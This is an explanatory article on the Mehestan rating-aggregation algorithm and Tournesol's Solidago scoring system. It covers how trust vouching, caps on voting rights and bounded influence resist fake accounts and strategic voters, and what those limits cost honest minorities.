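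Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, fixes this by comparing voters on the items they have both rated:

1. It stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, it compares the gaps they leave between the same two items. It combines these comparisons into a multiplier for each voter.
3. It compares the levels of their scores on shared items in the same way and shifts each voter's scores up or down.
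4. It takes the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

In the example, both groups score the second and third items 2/3 apart, so step 2 changes nobody's scale. With enough voters, step 3 lowers the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second group's by 1/6. The two groups then agree on both shared items, and the gaps between the four resulting scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, proportional to the gaps between the true scores.

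A plain average in steps 2 and 3 would let one voter distort everyone's scale. Mehestan instead limits how far each comparison can lie from the regularized median of the comparisons, and relaxes this limit as the number of voters grows. With enough voters, the result is the ordinary average. Each stage gets a resilience of $L/7$, so that one voter's total effect is at most $L$.

The protection requires a lot of participation. The theorem guarantees that Mehestan recovers unanimous opinions if every two voters have a pair of items that both rated differently, and each item has at least

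$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

ratings. For the four items above and an $L$ of 0.1, that is 1,280 ratings per item. Halving $L$ doubles the number. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer.

Their simulation had only 150 voters and 300 items. Each honest voter used a different scale, and some never rated the best items or the worst. With an $L$ of 0.1 and no attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once voters had rated enough items. When ratings were very sparse, it did worse than stretching each voter's scores and taking medians, because too few voters had rated the same items.

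In another test, the attackers rated every item and all submitted the same random scores, while honest voters rated about 8% of the items. If 10% of the voters are attackers, a typical item has about 15 false ratings and only 11 honest ones. Mehestan tolerated attackers much better with an $L$ of 0.1 than with no limit, because without a limit the attackers could distort the common scale.

### Gaining through ratings of other items

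The argument that a voter can't gain on one item assumes that everyone else's scores for it stay fixed. In Mehestan, a rating of one item can shift other voters' scores for all the items they rated. A simplified version, with only the shift in step 3 and an ordinary median, shows how a voter could exploit this.

Suppose two voters each give item A a 4 and item B a 2. Two others give item C a 4.5 and rate nothing else. A fifth voter has rated only B, thinks it deserves a 2, and wants A to finish ahead of C. If the fifth voter is honest, A scores 4 and C wins with 4.5.

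If the fifth voter gives B a 5 instead, the first two voters seem to be scoring too low. The rule averages the differences of 0, 0 and 3 on their shared item and raises all their scores by 1. A now scores 5 and beats C, although the fifth voter rated neither A nor C.

This is a deduction from the method, not a published result about Mehestan. The full algorithm would limit the shift. Changing a report can't move any score by more than $2L$, so a voter can gain at most 0.2 on an item when $L$ is 0.1. That may still be enough to reverse the order of two items with close scores, and a lie could affect many items at once.

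### How Solidago limits fake accounts

Tournesol is a nonprofit platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the six-stage system that has calculated the platform's scores since September 2023. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in only about 11 comparisons.

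The first stage gives each user a trust score from 0 to 1. Users get full trust if they confirm an email address from an organization that controls who can open an account, such as the World Health Organization. Addresses from free email services don't qualify, but trusted users can vouch for others. Someone who vouches for $k$ people passes on to each of them

$$\frac{0.8}{5 + k}$$

of their own trust. The 5 in the formula means that vouching for a second person hardly reduces what the first one receives.

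A fully trusted user who vouches for one newcomer gives them a trust of 0.13. If the same user vouches for 100 fake accounts, those accounts share a total of 0.76, which they can raise to about 3.2 by vouching for one another. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust, however many accounts are involved. Fake accounts get no trust unless a trusted user vouches for them, directly or through others.

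The second stage turns trust into voting rights on each video. Untrusted users get some influence, but the total they can receive beyond their trust is capped at

$$2 + 0.1 \times (\text{total trust of everyone who rated the video})$$

Suppose 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 fake accounts with no trust rate the same video. The fake accounts' combined vote is capped at 5, so each gets 0.005 of a vote, and the trusted users outweigh them six to one. If only two newcomers have rated a video, each gets a full vote. The cap is weakest when no trusted users have rated a video, and untrusted accounts can hold most of the votes whenever the raters' total trust is below about 2.2. Users can keep their ratings private, but private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders can't check them.

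### From comparisons to a displayed score

The third stage fits a separate set of scores to each user's comparisons, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows graded answers from −10 to 10. If a user judges a video more favorably in every comparison, that user's score for it cannot fall. The system also estimates how uncertain each score is, so that a user who has made few comparisons has less influence.

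The fourth stage uses a modified version of Mehestan to put users on a common scale. Most Tournesol users have rated too few videos for the original method, and the server is too small to compare every user with every other. Solidago therefore takes the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1 as a reference and adjusts the other users' scales to match theirs.

This saves computation but may weaken the protection. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods with a chosen reference set usually lose Lipschitz resilience, because scores can jump when the set changes. One vouch from a fully trusted user is enough to pass the trust threshold, so an attacker who gets one could try to join the reference group by being very active. Hoang and colleagues' resilience theorem for the fifth stage takes users' adjusted scores as given, so it doesn't cover changes in those scores.

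Solidago's fourth stage also sets the zero point of the scores, so that about 15% of rated videos fall below it. Zero is set this low because people mostly choose good videos to rate, so a video with average ratings is probably better than one nobody has rated.

The fifth stage combines the scores for each video. It uses a regularized quantile with an $L$ of 0.1, which aims for the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. This favors videos that most users consider good over those that half of them love and half of them hate. It does so by giving someone who wants a higher score a quarter of the pull of someone who wants a lower one. (The printed formula has these two weights the wrong way round and would aim for the 80th percentile.)

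The last stage converts a combined score $x$ into a displayed score between −100 and 100:

$$\frac{100x}{\sqrt{1 + x^2}}$$

With these settings, a single critic with a full vote can lower an otherwise unrated video's score to about −10, while a single supporter can raise it only to about 2.5. If no trusted user has rated the video, any number of fake accounts with no trust can move its score no lower than about −20 and no higher than about 5. Without the limits on voting rights and influence, one account could choose the score.

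Allowing for uncertainty brings back an incentive to exaggerate. To reflect doubt about a user's score, the formula weakens that user's pull when the result is close to that score. Suppose a critic with a full vote and an uncertainty of 0.5 thinks an otherwise unrated video deserves a displayed score of −5. An honest report produces about −0.8. If the uncertainty stays the same, the critic can get exactly −5 by answering as if the video deserved −32. The phantom argument doesn't apply here because it requires every voter to pull with full force at any distance from the result.

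### Testing the whole system

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users, with 100 runs for each setting. Trustworthy users had broadly similar tastes, while untrustworthy users had exactly the opposite preferences and vouched for one another. The final scores correlated more strongly with the true ones as the share of trustworthy users rose. With a small $L$, the correlation was positive even when most users were untrustworthy (the paper has "trustworthy" here, apparently by mistake). When most users were trustworthy, a larger $L$ gave more accurate scores.

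The simulation assumed that every user with a verified email address was honest, which is the assumption an attacker would most want to break. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt their votes to the rules or focus on videos with few ratings. On the real platform, several active users said the new system interpreted their ratings better, but Hoang and colleagues didn't collect feedback systematically.

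### What the limit costs honest minorities

Because each voter's influence is bounded, the number of votes an attacker needs is roughly proportional to how far they want to move a score. With an $L$ of 0.1, moving a score by 1 takes at least ten full votes, and Solidago's trust rules make those hard to fake. The limit also keeps scores from jumping when one person joins or leaves. It helps with privacy too, because a platform can hide any one voter's contribution by adding random noise in proportion to $L$.

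The same limit applies to people who are right. Suppose only eight viewers understand a video in a minority language, and all of them think it deserves a 3. An ordinary median would give it a 3, but the regularized median gives it 0.8. The group would need 30 members to get a 3. Under Tournesol's settings, which give supporters a quarter of the influence of critics, the eight viewers would get only 0.2, and the group would need 120 members to reach 3. Eight critics who spot dangerous medical advice still can't lower the score below −0.8.

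Votes alone don't distinguish such a group from eight colluding attackers. Trust scores help only if the platform can recognize the honest group in some other way. It can recognize staff of known institutions by their email domains, but most members of the public have to find someone trusted to vouch for them.

A larger $L$ lets small groups influence the result sooner, but it helps attackers in the same way. The right value so depends on how many users are hostile, which a platform rarely knows. A better algorithm may not remove this conflict. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover the opinion shared by a majority of active voters when the remaining voters may report anything.
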